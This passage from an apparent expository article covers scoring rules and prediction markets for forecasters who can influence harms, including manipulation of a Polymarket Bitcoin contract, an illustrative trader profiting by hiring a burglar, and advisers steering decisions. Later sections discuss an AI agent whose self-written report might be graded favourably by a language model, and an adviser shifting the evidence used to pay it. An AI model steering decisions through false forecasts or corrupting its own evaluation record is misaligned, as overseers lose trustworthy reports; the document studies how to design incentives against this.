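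Above 50%, however, the forecaster has no reason to reduce the risk either, unless it can bring the risk below 50%. Cutting a risk from 95% to 60% earns it nothing. If it reports 50% and then finds a way to avert the harm, it gains nothing from averting it, and any small outside interest, such as a repair contract, could give it a reason to prefer the harm. A lower cap fixes this, but more forecasters then give the same report whatever they believe. With a cap of 0.51, everyone who believes the risk is 30% or more reports 30%, and stands to lose 0.40 if the harm occurs.

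A cap above 0.75 is unsafe unless the principal combines it with a no-harm bonus. For example, the principal can get honest forecasts up to 80% by setting the cap at 0.96 and paying a bonus of 0.6. Above 50%, extending the range of honest forecasts by ten points adds 0.2 to the bonus, which reaches its maximum of 1 at 100%.

Forecasters who dislike risk may report 50% even without a cap, because that report earns 0.75 whether or not the event happens. Liu and Saona point out that a sufficiently cautious analyst would report 50% even if they believed the probability was 75%.

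### Why forecasts disappear where G is straight

All these results follow from the standard theory of scoring rules, and the graph of G shows them. The curve must never rise as the risk increases if the payments are to be safe, and it must also bend to draw out information.

Filing a report commits the forecaster to a straight line that touches G at its belief. If G is straight there, the line runs along the whole straight stretch, so the same report is best for every belief in that stretch. Frongillo and Kash also prove the converse, that G must be straight wherever different beliefs share a best report. Under the fixed payment, G is one straight line. With the loss limit of 0.25, G is straight from 0% to 75%, and with the payout cap of 0.75, it is straight from 50% to 100%.

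Limits on payments also limit how much the curve can bend. The slope of G is the forecaster's gain from harm, so if every payment lies between 0 and 1, the slope lies between −1 and 1. In a safe rule it lies between −1 and 0, so it can change by at most 1 over the whole range of risk, half as much as under the plain Brier reward. The designer chooses where that change happens. The full bonus rule spreads it evenly, while the payout cap puts it all below 50%. The loss limit delays it until 75%. Below that point the curve stays steep and the rule pays well for prevention, but forecasts carry no information.

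The table compares the rules after scaling them so that all payments lie between 0 and 1. In the table, "research" means the investigation that moves a 30% belief to 10% three-quarters of the time and to 90% the rest of the time.

| Rule | Pay at 10% risk | Pay at 30% risk | Pay at 95% risk | Reward for research | Honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier reward (unsafe) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.953 | 0.12 | All |
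| Full bonus, halved | 0.905 | 0.745 | 0.501 | 0.06 | All |
| Payout cap of 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.08 | Up to 50% |
| Loss limit of 0.25, rescaled | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.202 | 0.027 | Above 75% |
| Fixed payment if no harm | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 | None |

### Paying for research within the limits

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) shows that when payments must lie between 0 and 1, the rule that gives a forecaster the strongest reason to investigate has a V-shaped G, with its point at the forecaster's initial belief. This rule only distinguishes reports above that belief from reports below it. For the research in the table, it offers a reward of 0.214, compared with 0.12 for the Brier reward.

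The right arm of this V slopes upwards, so an acting forecaster could profit from harm. A safe rule with the same limits can offer at most 0.15 for this research. The rule that reaches this maximum lets the forecaster choose between a certain 0.70 and a bet that pays 1 if there is no harm and 0 if there is. Someone who believes the risk is below 30% takes the bet, and everyone else takes the certain payment. This rule rewards research better than any safe rule in the table, but it gives the principal a forecast with only two possible values.

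The principal must also know the forecaster's initial belief. If the forecaster starts at 60% and its research will move it to 40% or 80%, it takes the certain 0.70 either way and earns nothing extra from the research. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) reports simulations in which the principal lacked this kind of knowledge, and the V-shaped rule performed worst of the rules tested.

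Papireddygari and Waggoner set no ceiling on payments and look for the cheapest way to buy research from a forecaster that can never owe money. They offer the forecaster a choice of bets, one for each outcome, each paying only if that outcome occurs. Suppose the research costs the forecaster $50,000. By their formula, one bet pays $100,000 if there is no harm, the other pays about $233,000 if there is, and the principal spends $120,000 on average. A forecaster that can change the risk would do better to skip the research, raise the risk to 95% and bet on harm, which would earn it an expected $222,000. Cutting the risk to 10% and betting against harm would earn it an expected $90,000.

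The cheapest safe contract for the same research lets the forecaster choose between a guaranteed $233,000 and a bet that pays $333,000 if there is no harm. It costs the principal about $283,000 on average, more than twice as much. The forecaster could collect $233,000 of that without doing any research, by taking the guaranteed payment.

Limited liability alone doesn't make a contract safe. Dütting and colleagues give an example with six possible outcomes in which the principal's best contract pays the agent about 3.93 when the outcome is worth 5 and nothing when it is worth 5.2. A salesperson on such terms would have a reason to hide or cancel orders. Economists often also require that pay never fall as the outcome improves, which prevents such sabotage. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Innes. For a single harm, this requirement amounts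 to the condition Shi and colleagues set for proper scoring rules.

Risk aversion further narrows the choice of payment rules. Liu and Saona identify the rules under which forecasters report honestly however risk-averse they are, within a standard model of risk aversion. Except when the forecaster reports complete certainty, the payment under such a rule either does not depend on the report or is larger if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and smaller if it does not, with both amounts fixed. The second kind of rule pays a forecaster more when a harm it called likely occurs, so the only safe rule left is one where payment does not depend on the report. A principal who wants payment to depend on the report has to know how risk-averse the forecaster is or pay in lottery tickets.

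## Prediction markets funded to reward protection

A principal who doesn't know which forecaster to hire can open a prediction market, where anyone may bet on whether the event will happen. Traders usually bet by buying and selling shares. When the event is a harm, a harm share pays $1 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a safety share does the reverse. If harm shares trade at 5 cents, traders put the probability of harm at about 5%. One share of each kind always pays $1 in total, so selling a harm share at 5 cents is the same bet as buying a safety share at 95 cents.

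A trader who can influence the event is an acting forecaster. But a contract with one forecaster fixes the most that forecaster can earn from harm, while the most a trader can earn from harm in a market depends on how much others will bet against that trader.

### Traders who know and traders who act

In July 2003 the press reported that DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, was planning the Policy Analysis Market for bets on geopolitical risks. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives mild examples, such as the growth of Egypt's non-oil output or whether US forces would leave a certain country within two years. But the plan did not rule out contracts on specific events, which raised fears that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. The project ended before any trading began, so it gives no evidence about whether anyone would have.

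Monthly trading on the two biggest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Many suspicions about these markets concern inside information. In January 2026, just before US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a Polymarket account bet more than $30,000 that he would be out of power by the end of the month. It collected more than $400,000, according to *Prediction markets can take bets on outlandish events that 'get laundered into legitimacy'* (Ma, 2026).

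If the bettor knew about the raid, the bet was unfair to whoever took the other side and may have leaked a military secret. It also made the price more accurate, and it didn't cause the raid. A bet by someone with the power to order a raid would create a different problem, because it would give them a reason to order it. Ritchie Torres, a member of Congress, has addressed both problems. He introduced a bill to stop federal officials from trading on nonpublic information, and he told CNN that an official who bets has "a perverse incentive to advocate for policy decisions" that make the bet pay off.

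People with inside knowledge of an event can often influence it too. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can sway it. It is hard to tell from trading records alone what a winning bettor knew or did. After the November 2026 US elections, the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting story*, looked at the trader's wider record and found other possible explanations.

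Much better evidence of traders changing an outcome comes from a market on the price of Bitcoin. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. After the launch, net orders in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was close to even, when a small push to the price could decide it. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows then reversed within ten seconds, which real news would not explain.

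Dai and colleagues classed a window as manipulated if its late orders were among the most unusual 10%. When late orders in those windows went against a side with at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. A nearly decided bet carries almost no risk, which counts against the other explanation the researchers considered, that traders were only buying or selling Bitcoin to offset the risk of their bets.

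They attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 of about 243,000 accounts. They chose these accounts by their winnings in the manipulated windows, without seeing who placed the orders on Binance, so the figure partly reflects the selection method. The market's response to a later rule change is more convincing evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The suspicious orders largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer overturned results.

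A bettor who can't change an event may still be able to change the record of it, for example by pressuring the official or journalist whose account settles the bet. A forecaster who gets a bonus when no harm occurs has a similar incentive to hide an outage, but in a market some people gain by hiding a harm and others by inventing one. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) accuses the current markets of distorting information more generally.

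US law requires that every contract on a registered exchange be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues argue that short contracts on asset prices raise the concern behind this standard. The Commodity Exchange Act also allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, to prohibit contracts on war, terrorism or assassination that it finds contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the commission adopted a rule that bars exchanges from listing contracts on these subjects, regardless of who would profit. The rule would therefore also cover a market on terrorist attacks in which the public could bet only on safety.

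### The insurer and the burglar

Suppose an insurer has covered a building in an unfamiliar city and wants to know how likely a burglary is. It opens a market and funds both sides at 5%, so that a trader can stake $10,000 on either outcome without moving the price. A trader spends $10,000 on 200,000 harm shares and hires a burglar for $2,000. The shares pay $200,000, so the trader makes a profit of $188,000. The insurer loses $190,000 on the market and also has to pay the claim.

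Lsusr suggests in *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control* that a prediction market breaks down once its liquidity (the amount people can bet without moving the price much) exceeds the cost of influencing the outcome. For unlikely harms, the danger begins at much lower liquidity, because a bettor who pays someone, such as a burglar, to cause the harm can cover that cost from winnings much larger than the stake. At 5 cents a share, a stake of about $105 wins $2,000.

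Limits on stakes are weak protection for the same reason. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that older markets kept individual positions small (PredictIt's limit in 2025 was $3,500 per market), while some newer platforms allow positions of several million dollars. But even $3,500 would buy 70,000 harm shares at 5 cents each, and the trader would be $64,500 ahead after paying the burglar. To deter burglary, the insurer would have to limit how much a trader can win.

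The insurer could instead fund only one side of the market by offering to buy up to 200,000 harm shares at 5 cents each, for a total of $10,000, and selling none. Traders can then earn money from the insurer only by selling it harm shares, which is a bet on safety. A trader who sells all 200,000 gains $10,000 if there is no burglary and loses $190,000 if there is one, and so has a strong financial reason not to hire a burglar. If a guard would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, the trader's expected profit would rise from zero to $8,000, so the trader could pay up to $8,000 for the guard without expecting a loss.

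The insurer's cost depends on the true risk. If the true risk is 4%, traders sell the insurer all the shares for $10,000, and the shares pay back $8,000 on average, so the insurer's expected loss is $2,000. If the true risk is above 5% and nobody can reduce it, nobody sells and the insurer pays nothing.

The standing offer is a safe payment rule in the sense of Shi and colleagues. If the insurer bids b for a harm share, a trader expects to earn b − q on each share sold when the risk q is below b, and has nothing to gain by selling when q is above b. G(q) therefore falls until q reaches b and is flat after that. If the bid is 30 cents, the system that can leave a risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95% expects to earn 0, 20 or 0 cents a share, respectively. The incentives are the same as in the safe research contract that offered a choice between a certain 0.70 and a bet on no harm,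 but here the trader puts up the 0.70.

Because G is flat above the insurer's bid, the insurer can't tell how high the risk is when it exceeds the bid. If nobody sells at 5 cents, the risk could be 6% or 60%. A ladder of bids is more informative. Suppose the insurer bids for 10,000 shares at each whole cent from 10 cents down to 1. At a true risk of 8%, traders sell at 10 and 9 cents, and the insurer expects to lose $300. At 4%, they sell at every price from 10 cents down to 5, and it expects to lose $2,100. This is about what the single bid cost, and it gives the insurer a much better estimate. But traders sell 60,000 shares instead of 200,000, so each percentage point they take off the risk afterwards earns them $600 instead of $2,000.

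Even a trader who could protect the building might turn the offer down. Selling all 200,000 shares ties up $190,000 of the trader's own money for an expected profit of $8,000, a return of 4.2% before paying the guard. Competition makes protection even less likely. If ten traders have each sold 20,000 shares, each gains only $800 when the risk falls from 5% to 1%, so none of them will pay $5,000 for a guard, although together they would gain $8,000.

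The market is useful when the insurer doesn't know what would protect the building or who could do it. If the insurer already knows that a guard would work, it should hire one instead.

### Who may own harm shares

Funding one side lets the insurer control only what its own money rewards. If the market is open, traders can still sell harm shares to one another. Someone planning a burglary can bid 6 cents, a cent more than the insurer, and anyone who thinks the risk is under 5% will prefer to sell to the planner. Buying 10,000 shares costs $600 and pays $10,000, which leaves $7,400 after the burglar's fee. That money comes from the traders who sold the shares, but the insurer still has to pay the claim. Traders who suspect such a plan may refuse to sell, but the planner needs only a few willing sellers.

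The insurer can prevent this within its own market by making itself the only buyer of harm shares. Traders who change their minds could buy back the shares they had sold, but no more, so only the insurer would ever own any. The insurer would have to check identities, since one person or AI trading agent can open many accounts. It would also have to forbid bets in other markets, much as a company that pays an adviser in shares has to forbid short-selling.

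The insurer, however, now gains from the harm itself. Its 200,000 shares pay $200,000 if a burglary happens. If the claim costs only $50,000, a burglary leaves the insurer $150,000 better off.

Insurance law has long dealt with this problem through the rule of insurable interest, which lets people insure only what they stand to lose. Britain's Marine Insurance Act of 1745 banned people from taking out policies on British ships if they had no interest in the ship or cargo. According to its preamble, such policies had led to the fraudulent loss of many ships. The Life Assurance Act of 1774 extended the rule to lives and limited the payout to the value of the policyholder's interest.

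Applied to the market, the rule would let the insurer buy at most 50,000 shares, one for each dollar it would lose on the claim. A trader who sells it all of them and then cuts the risk of burglary from 5% to 1% gains $2,000, which is what the cut is worth to an insurer facing a $50,000 claim. In effect the insurer has sold its risk to the trader, much as McCarthy thought a principal should sell a business to the contractor who runs it. The insurer no longer gains or loses from a burglary, so it has no financial reason to take precautions of its own. If it can help reduce the risk, for example by insisting on better locks, it should buy fewer shares and keep part of the risk.

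### One bonus cannot cover a whole market

In a market for ordinary shares, a trader needs someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way around this, the market scoring rule. The sponsor posts a starting forecast, and each trader in turn may replace the current forecast p with a new one, p′. The trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one:

S(p′, y) − S(p, y).

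When the sponsor adds up these payments, the intermediate scores cancel, so its total payment is only the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. Under the Brier reward, with a starting forecast of 50%, that total is at most 0.25, however many traders there are. A contract with one forecaster under the same rule can cost the sponsor up to 1.

A no-harm bonus of B = 1 makes the Brier reward safe for a single forecaster, so a sponsor might try adding it to the score in the market. This has no effect. If no harm occurs, the new forecast's score includes the bonus, but so does the old forecast's score, and the trader receives only the difference. The gain from harm for a trader who moves the forecast from p to p′ is

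(2p′ − 1) − (2p − 1) = 2(p′ − p)

for any value of B. Everyone who raises the forecast gains from harm, and everyone who lowers it gains from safety.

Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't help. The gain from harm is always the slope of G at p′ minus its slope at p. Since G is convex, a trader who raises the forecast never loses from harm, and under a strictly proper rule always gains from it.

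The market also gives a trader a stronger incentive to cause harm than a contract gives a single forecaster. A trader who believes the risk is q and moves the forecast from p to q expects to earn (q − p)². Suppose the forecast is 30% when the system in the running example starts trading. The system expects to earn nothing if it leaves the risk at 30%, 0.04 if it cuts the risk to 10%, and 0.4225 if it raises the risk to 95%. Causing the harm therefore pays 0.3825 more than preventing it, compared with 0.0425 more under the plain Brier reward. The gap is larger because the market rewards changes to the forecast, and 95% is much further from 30% than 10% is.

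To make the market safe, the sponsor has to pay each trader a separate bonus outside the score. For a trader who starts from a forecast of p, the slope of G is 2(q − p) − B, so the bonus has to be at least 2(1 − p). At a starting forecast of 30%, this is 1.4. The system's expected payoff is then 0.98 if it leaves the risk alone, 1.30 if it cuts the risk and about 0.49 if it raises it.

These bonuses don't cancel from one trader to the next. Suppose each unit of score is worth $1 million, the forecast starts at 30%, and ten traders each leave it unchanged. If no harm occurs, the sponsor owes them $14 million in bonuses, whereas the market scores alone could cost it at most $490,000. Traders can collect the bonus without knowing anything, and one trader who can pass as ten people can collect it ten times.

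Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of expense is unavoidable. With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal more than an unaligned one by a factor proportional to n. This is roughly because an ordinary market can pay the traders who were right out of the losses of those who were wrong. When nobody may gain from harm, all the forecasters have to bet that no harm will occur, and if they are right, only the principal can pay them.

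The result depends on how strong a guarantee the principal wants. By Shi and colleagues' definition, a mechanism guarantees an incentive c only if every forecaster has that much reason to report truthfully, whatever the others have reported. A principal can pay less by giving up this guarantee.

The insurer's ladder of bids is one way to do so. Suppose the sponsor bids for two harm shares in total, spread evenly over every price from $1 down to zero. A trader who sells to every bid above p gains 1 − p² if no harm occurs and loses (1 − p)² if it does, the same payments as under the full bonus rule after the fee. Later traders can sell to the bids that remain, so the ladder works like a market scoring rule in which the forecast can only go down. No trader gains from harm, and the sponsor never pays more than $1 for the two shares, however many traders take part. But the sponsor receives no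 bad news. If the first trader lowers the forecast for a dam failure to 10% and the second then discovers a crack, the second cannot earn anything by revealing it.

### Smaller trades

The required bonus shrinks if traders can't move the forecast very far. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) proposes such a limit for a different purpose, to guard against a manipulator who wants to push the forecast up, doesn't care about losing money and has no influence on the event. Their example is a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper, where the paper's author bids up the forecast in the hope of getting tenure.

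In their scheme, traders take repeated turns, and each can move the forecast by at most L per turn. An honest trader stops using the full limit once the forecast reaches what the trader believes. The manipulator, posing as someone with extremely favourable information, usually keeps pushing for longer. The sponsor can therefore use the forecast as it stands when all but one of the traders have revealed what they know. In simulations with two traders and small limits, the manipulator finished last more than 80% of the time in most settings. In the best cases, stopping early cut the error to about a tenth. The method worked less well when honest traders also tended to have very favourable information. Huang and Shoham assume that honest traders don't suspect a manipulator and think only about their current trade.

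False prices are a concern for a principal who relies on them, for instance to decide on an evacuation. When Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets, the effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to manipulate. Earlier theory was more reassuring, because it held that manipulators attract informed traders, who can profit by trading against them. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, large biased bettors moved prices only temporarily, but the effect lasted longer when other bettors followed the crowd.

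The limit also caps what a trader can gain by causing the harm, at 2L under the Brier reward. With a limit of ten percentage points, a bonus of 0.2 is enough to offset that gain, compared with 1.4 for a trader who starts from 30% and has no limit. With both the limit and the bonus, the system in the running example expects 0.21 from cutting the risk to 10%, 0.14 from leaving it alone and 0.13 from raising it to 95%. The limit isn't enough without the bonus, because the system would then expect 0.12 from raising the risk and only 0.03 from cutting it.

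For this purpose, the limit has to apply to a trader's total position. Huang and Shoham's limit applies to each turn, so a trader who comes back ten times could still build up a large stake in the harm. The total cost of the bonuses still grows with the number of traders, though each bonus is smaller. The limit also reduces the pay for information. A trader who discovers that the risk is really 95% earns 0.12 instead of 0.4225 for reporting it. Di and colleagues similarly object that limits on trading may keep traders from revealing everything they know.

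### Making interference expensive

Di and colleagues rely on what traders gain or lose outside the market, and they set no trading limits and pay no bonus inside it. Each week the two employees in their model, Alice and Bob, choose high or low effort on their shared project and then update its forecast under a quadratic market scoring rule. The chance of success depends on their combined effort, weighted by how much influence each has.

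Alice and Bob both work hard and forecast success if the weekly reward for high effort is more than half the square of the more influential employee's share of the influence. If they are equally influential, this threshold is 1/8 of a point, on a scale where the best and worst scores differ by 2 points. If that difference is worth $1 million, each of them must earn more than $62,500 a week for working hard. If effort instead has a cost above the same threshold and Alice has less than a third of the influence, both slack off, as they would without the market, and accurately forecast failure. If effort has no reward or cost, their influence is equal and the starting forecast is 75%, Alice slacks off in both weeks while Bob works hard, and their forecasts are not truthful.

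The proof covers two-week projects, and four-week projects if the reward is high enough. Simulations of longer projects were inconclusive. The model has only two traders, both indifferent to risk, and each assumes the other thinks only about the current week. Di and colleagues call for experiments to test whether the result holds in practice.

For a principal worried about harm, the hardest assumption to meet is that the employer immediately sees who is working hard and pays accordingly. A principal who can observe prevention that well could pay for it directly and may not need the market's incentives. Sabotage is also often harder to observe than slacking.

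A sponsor can make interference more expensive, without watching anyone, by choosing a question whose answer is hard to change. Polymarket did this when it settled its Bitcoin contract on an average price. A longer window has a similar effect. Dai and colleagues found that late orders rose by only about 7% at the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, with no detectable effect on the price. The insurer could likewise ask how many burglaries will occur across the whole city. A trader would have to arrange many burglaries to change the answer, but the insurer would learn less about the building it covers.

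## Paying an adviser in shares of the outcome

An adviser with no direct power over an event can still affect how it turns out, because the principal acts on the adviser's predictions. In an example Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm (2010), an adviser understates the odds of an action with a 50% chance of success so that the principal takes one with a 25% chance instead. This raises the adviser's expected Brier score from −0.25 to about −0.19 (from 0.75 to about 0.81 as a Brier reward).

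The adviser's record would never reveal the error, because its forecast for the action taken is right. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but counterfactually incorrect, meaning it is wrong only about an action nobody tried.

The incentive to steer can be much stronger than in this example. With several possible outcomes, one form of the Brier score pays the adviser twice the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all their probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare an excellent action with equally likely outcomes to a bad action with a certain outcome. If the excellent action has ten possible outcomes, an honest adviser expects to be paid 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad one.

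Sometimes paying for accuracy fails to produce a correct forecast even for the action taken. Suppose a council will reinforce a dam only if its adviser promises that a reinforced dam cannot fail. The true risk of failure is 10% with the work and 50% without it. If the adviser is honest, the council does not reinforce the dam, and the adviser expects a Brier reward of 0.75. If the adviser falsely promises a 0% risk, the council does the work, and the adviser expects 0.90. The lie happens to help the council here, but the forecast is wrong. Boeken and colleagues use the same construction to prove that standard scoring rules fail if the principal may respond to forecasts in any way. To do better, the designer has to assume something about how the principal decides.

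### Asking for a recommendation

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, a principal asks an expert which action to take from a fixed list and what will happen if it takes that action. The principal always follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to a formula announced in advance, called a decision scoring rule. The payment can't depend on what the other actions would have led to, since nobody observes that. A decision scoring rule is proper if the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the principal and honestly forecasting its outcome.

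The system in the running example fits this model if it recommends one of its three options and the principal carries it out. The options are to leave the risk at 30%, cut it to 10% or raise it to 95%.

The simplest proper rule pays the adviser a fixed share of the result. An adviser that receives 1% of the project's earnings will recommend the most valuable action. But it receives the same 1% whatever it predicts, so the principal learns which action is best but not how well that action is likely to go.

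In the model, the principal can also learn something privately before acting, such as the result of an inspection. The expert recommends an action for each possible result. The principal can use an ordinary Brier score to pay for an accurate forecast of the inspection result, because the recommendation doesn't affect what the inspector finds. This is a useful way to buy forecasts, as long as the adviser can't tamper with the inspection.

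### Why only the expected utility can be bought

A proper decision scoring rule can't reward any detail of the outcome forecast beyond its expected utility. In the network example, no outage has a utility of 1, a short outage 0.9 and a long one 0. A certain short outage and a 10% chance of a long one, with no outage otherwise, both have an expected utility of 0.9, so the expert has no reason to say which it expects.

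Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof begins with two actions that, like these, have the same expected utility. An expert that describes them honestly must expect the same pay for both. If, for example, the certain short outage paid the expert 0.05 more, the expert would still recommend it even if the principal's prospects under it worsened very slightly, making it the worse action.

So G, the highest expected payment available at each belief, is the same for all beliefs with the same expected utility. Where G is flat, the expert loses nothing by reporting one belief when it holds another. To see why, suppose the false report is a blend of the expert's true belief and a third belief, and all three have the same expected utility. Averaged over the two blended beliefs, the false report pays exactly as much as an honest one. Because the rule is proper, the false report can't pay more than an honest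 one under either belief, so it must pay the same under both.

The theorem doesn't cover reports that give zero probability to something the expert thinks possible, so the principal can fine an expert when an outcome the expert ruled out occurs. The expert can easily avoid the fine by giving every outcome at least a tiny probability.

The payment must therefore be a linear function of the utility obtained. For any given report, a guaranteed result and a gamble with the same average utility must pay the expert the same on average, and only a linear function does this for every gamble. The slope can vary with the report but must never be negative, because the expert would then earn the most by recommending the worst action available.

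When only one harm is possible, the principal loses no information by learning only the expected utility. If utility is 1 without the harm and 0 with it, an expected utility of 0.9 means a 10% risk of harm. With three or more possible outcomes, different sets of probabilities can give the same expected utility, so the principal can't always work out how likely each outcome is.

A principal that wants to make its own decision from detailed forecasts must also choose which details to ask for. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) give the example of a company that can keep its old software or install an update, with utilities of 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. When the adviser forecasts all four outcomes separately, the old software has an expected utility of 7.6 and the update 7.45. If the adviser instead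 combines the two kinds of failure and the company treats them as equally likely, the old software appears to have an expected utility of 7.1 and the update about 7.8, so the company wrongly installs the update.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to supply the simplest set of outcomes that still leads to the right decision. The crudest description is sometimes all the principal needs, so the rule would have to pay most for it, and the adviser could then give it every time. They solve this by paying a second adviser to add any detail that changes the decision.

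### Shares at rising prices

Because the payment is linear in utility, the adviser in effect owns shares in the principal's project. Each share pays 1 per unit of utility. The slope is the number of shares, and the rest of the formula is what the adviser paid for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares, with each further share costing at least as much as the one before. The adviser buys until the next share would cost more than the adviser expects it to pay. The price at which it stops reveals the expected utility, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best action.

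In their simplest rule, the adviser reports an expected utility m and receives

m·u − m²/2,

where u is 1 if no harm occurs and 0 if it does. The adviser buys m shares (a fraction of one share), starting at a price of zero and ending at a price of m. The average price is m/2, which makes the total cost m²/2.

Suppose the principal divides one share worth $1 million into 100 certificates, each of which pays $10,000 if no harm occurs. The first costs $100, the second $200, and so on up to $10,000 for the last. An adviser that puts the risk at 10% values each certificate at $9,000, so it buys 90 of them for a total of $409,500. It expects to receive $810,000.

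If the probability of harm is q, the true expected utility is 1 − q, and the adviser's expected payment is

m(1 − q) − m²/2 = (1 − q)²/2 − (m − (1 − q))²/2.

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when m = 1 − q, so honest reporting is best and earns (1 − q)²/2.

| Recommended option | Report m | Pay if no harm | Pay if harm | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the risk at 30% | 0.70 | 0.455 | −0.245 | 0.245 |
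| Cut the risk to 10% | 0.90 | 0.495 | −0.405 | 0.405 |
| Raise the risk to 95% | 0.05 | 0.04875 | −0.00125 | 0.00125 |

This is another form of the Brier reward with the full no-harm bonus. That rule pays 1 − (p − y)² + (1 − y). Substituting p = 1 − m and y = 1 − u gives 1 − (u − m)² + u, which simplifies to 1 + 2mu − m² because u is either 0 or 1, so u² equals u. Subtracting 1 and halving gives m·u − m²/2. Doing the same to the bonus rule's expected payments of 1.49, 1.81 and 1.0025 gives the last column of the table.

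Counting shares also shows what goes wrong in Othman and Sandholm's example. Under the plain Brier reward, an adviser that gives a project a probability of success s earns 2s − 1 more if it succeeds than if it fails, so the adviser holds 2s − 1 shares. It holds no shares at a forecast of 50% and minus half a share at 25%, so at 25% it has bet against the project it steered the principal into. A bonus of 1 for success adds one share to every holding, so holdings range from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1.

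Othman and Sandholm also described which smooth payment rules work when there are only two outcomes. One of their conditions is that the adviser must be paid more after a success than after a failure, whatever the forecast. The plain Brier reward fails this condition whenever the forecast probability of success is below 50%. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the payment after a success must also rise with the forecast probability of success, which Othman and Sandholm seem to have left out.

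The principal can choose the prices to suit its decision. Suppose a dam owner cares mainly about whether the risk of failure is 1% or 5%. If the owner spreads the prices of one share evenly between 0.90 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, an adviser that believes the risk is 1% but reports 5% loses 0.008 instead of 0.0008. But an adviser that believes the risk is above 10% now buys nothing, so it has no stake in what the owner does. The owner can restore that stake by giving the adviser some free shares before selling the rest.

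An adviser under this rule can lose at most 0.5, which happens if it reports that harm is impossible and the harm occurs. On a $1 million share, a guaranteed payment to cover that loss would be $500,000.

### What the shares have to outweigh

An adviser with other interests will weigh them against its shares. Suppose the adviser is a contractor that will earn 0.2 from repairs if the principal leaves the risk at 30%. It would then earn 0.445 by recommending that option and 0.405 by recommending that the principal cut the risk. If the principal sells it twice as many shares at the same prices, those amounts become 0.69 and 0.81, so the contractor recommends cutting the risk.

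The principal could also deduct 0.2 whenever it chooses the option that brings the repair work, using Boutilier's method of cancelling a private interest. The contractor may then prefer to give no advice. If the lowest risk the contractor can offer is 50%, honest advice earns it only 0.125, and it may expect the principal to choose the repair option anyway without advice. Boutilier shows that to prevent this, the expert's total expected gain from taking part must always be at least its private gain from the decision it likes best. Here a fixed fee of 0.2 for giving advice would be enough. Boutilier adds that some principals don't need to pay for participation, such as managers who can require employees to give forecasts.

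Paying in shares also depends on an honest record of what happened. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies paid advice that a language model may interpret, act on and later grade. Advice is supposed to influence the decision, but Della Penna argues that it should not influence the evidence used to pay the adviser. For example, an AI agent that recommends a plan for moving a company's systems to new servers could be paid based on hidden tests and later audits. A language model that reads the agent's own report may be a poor judge, since such models tend to favour text they recognise as their own.

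Della Penna calculates how much an adviser can influence the record before a payment rule stops rewarding honest advice. Let L be the most the adviser's pay can change when the recorded result changes, and let ε be the most the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the recorded results. The advantage of honest advice then falls by at most 2Lε, and it falls by that full amount in the worst case. In the running example, recommending the 10% option earns 0.16 more than leaving the risk alone, and L is at most 1. If the adviser can shift the record by five percentage points, the advantage may shrink to 0.06, which still favors honest advice if the adviser has no other interests.

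The guarantee disappears at eight points, and selling more shares can't restore it, because doubling the shares doubles the reward for corrupting the record as well as the reward for good advice. A principal can sell more shares to outbid a repair contract but has to protect the record by other means.

### Several advisers

A principal can consult many people about a decision by opening a separate prediction market for each possible action. Traders in each market bet on what will happen if the principal takes that action. The principal then takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets in the other markets. Robin Hanson and others proposed such markets from the late 1990s, and Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Othman and Sandholm with first pointing out the incentive problem in these markets. A trader can make a good action look bad without losing money, because if the principal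 is misled into rejecting that action, the principal cancels all bets on it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any honest system for several experts must pay each expert according to a proper decision scoring rule, as if it were the only expert. They assume that, whatever the other experts report, an expert's own information could still support any action and any forecast.

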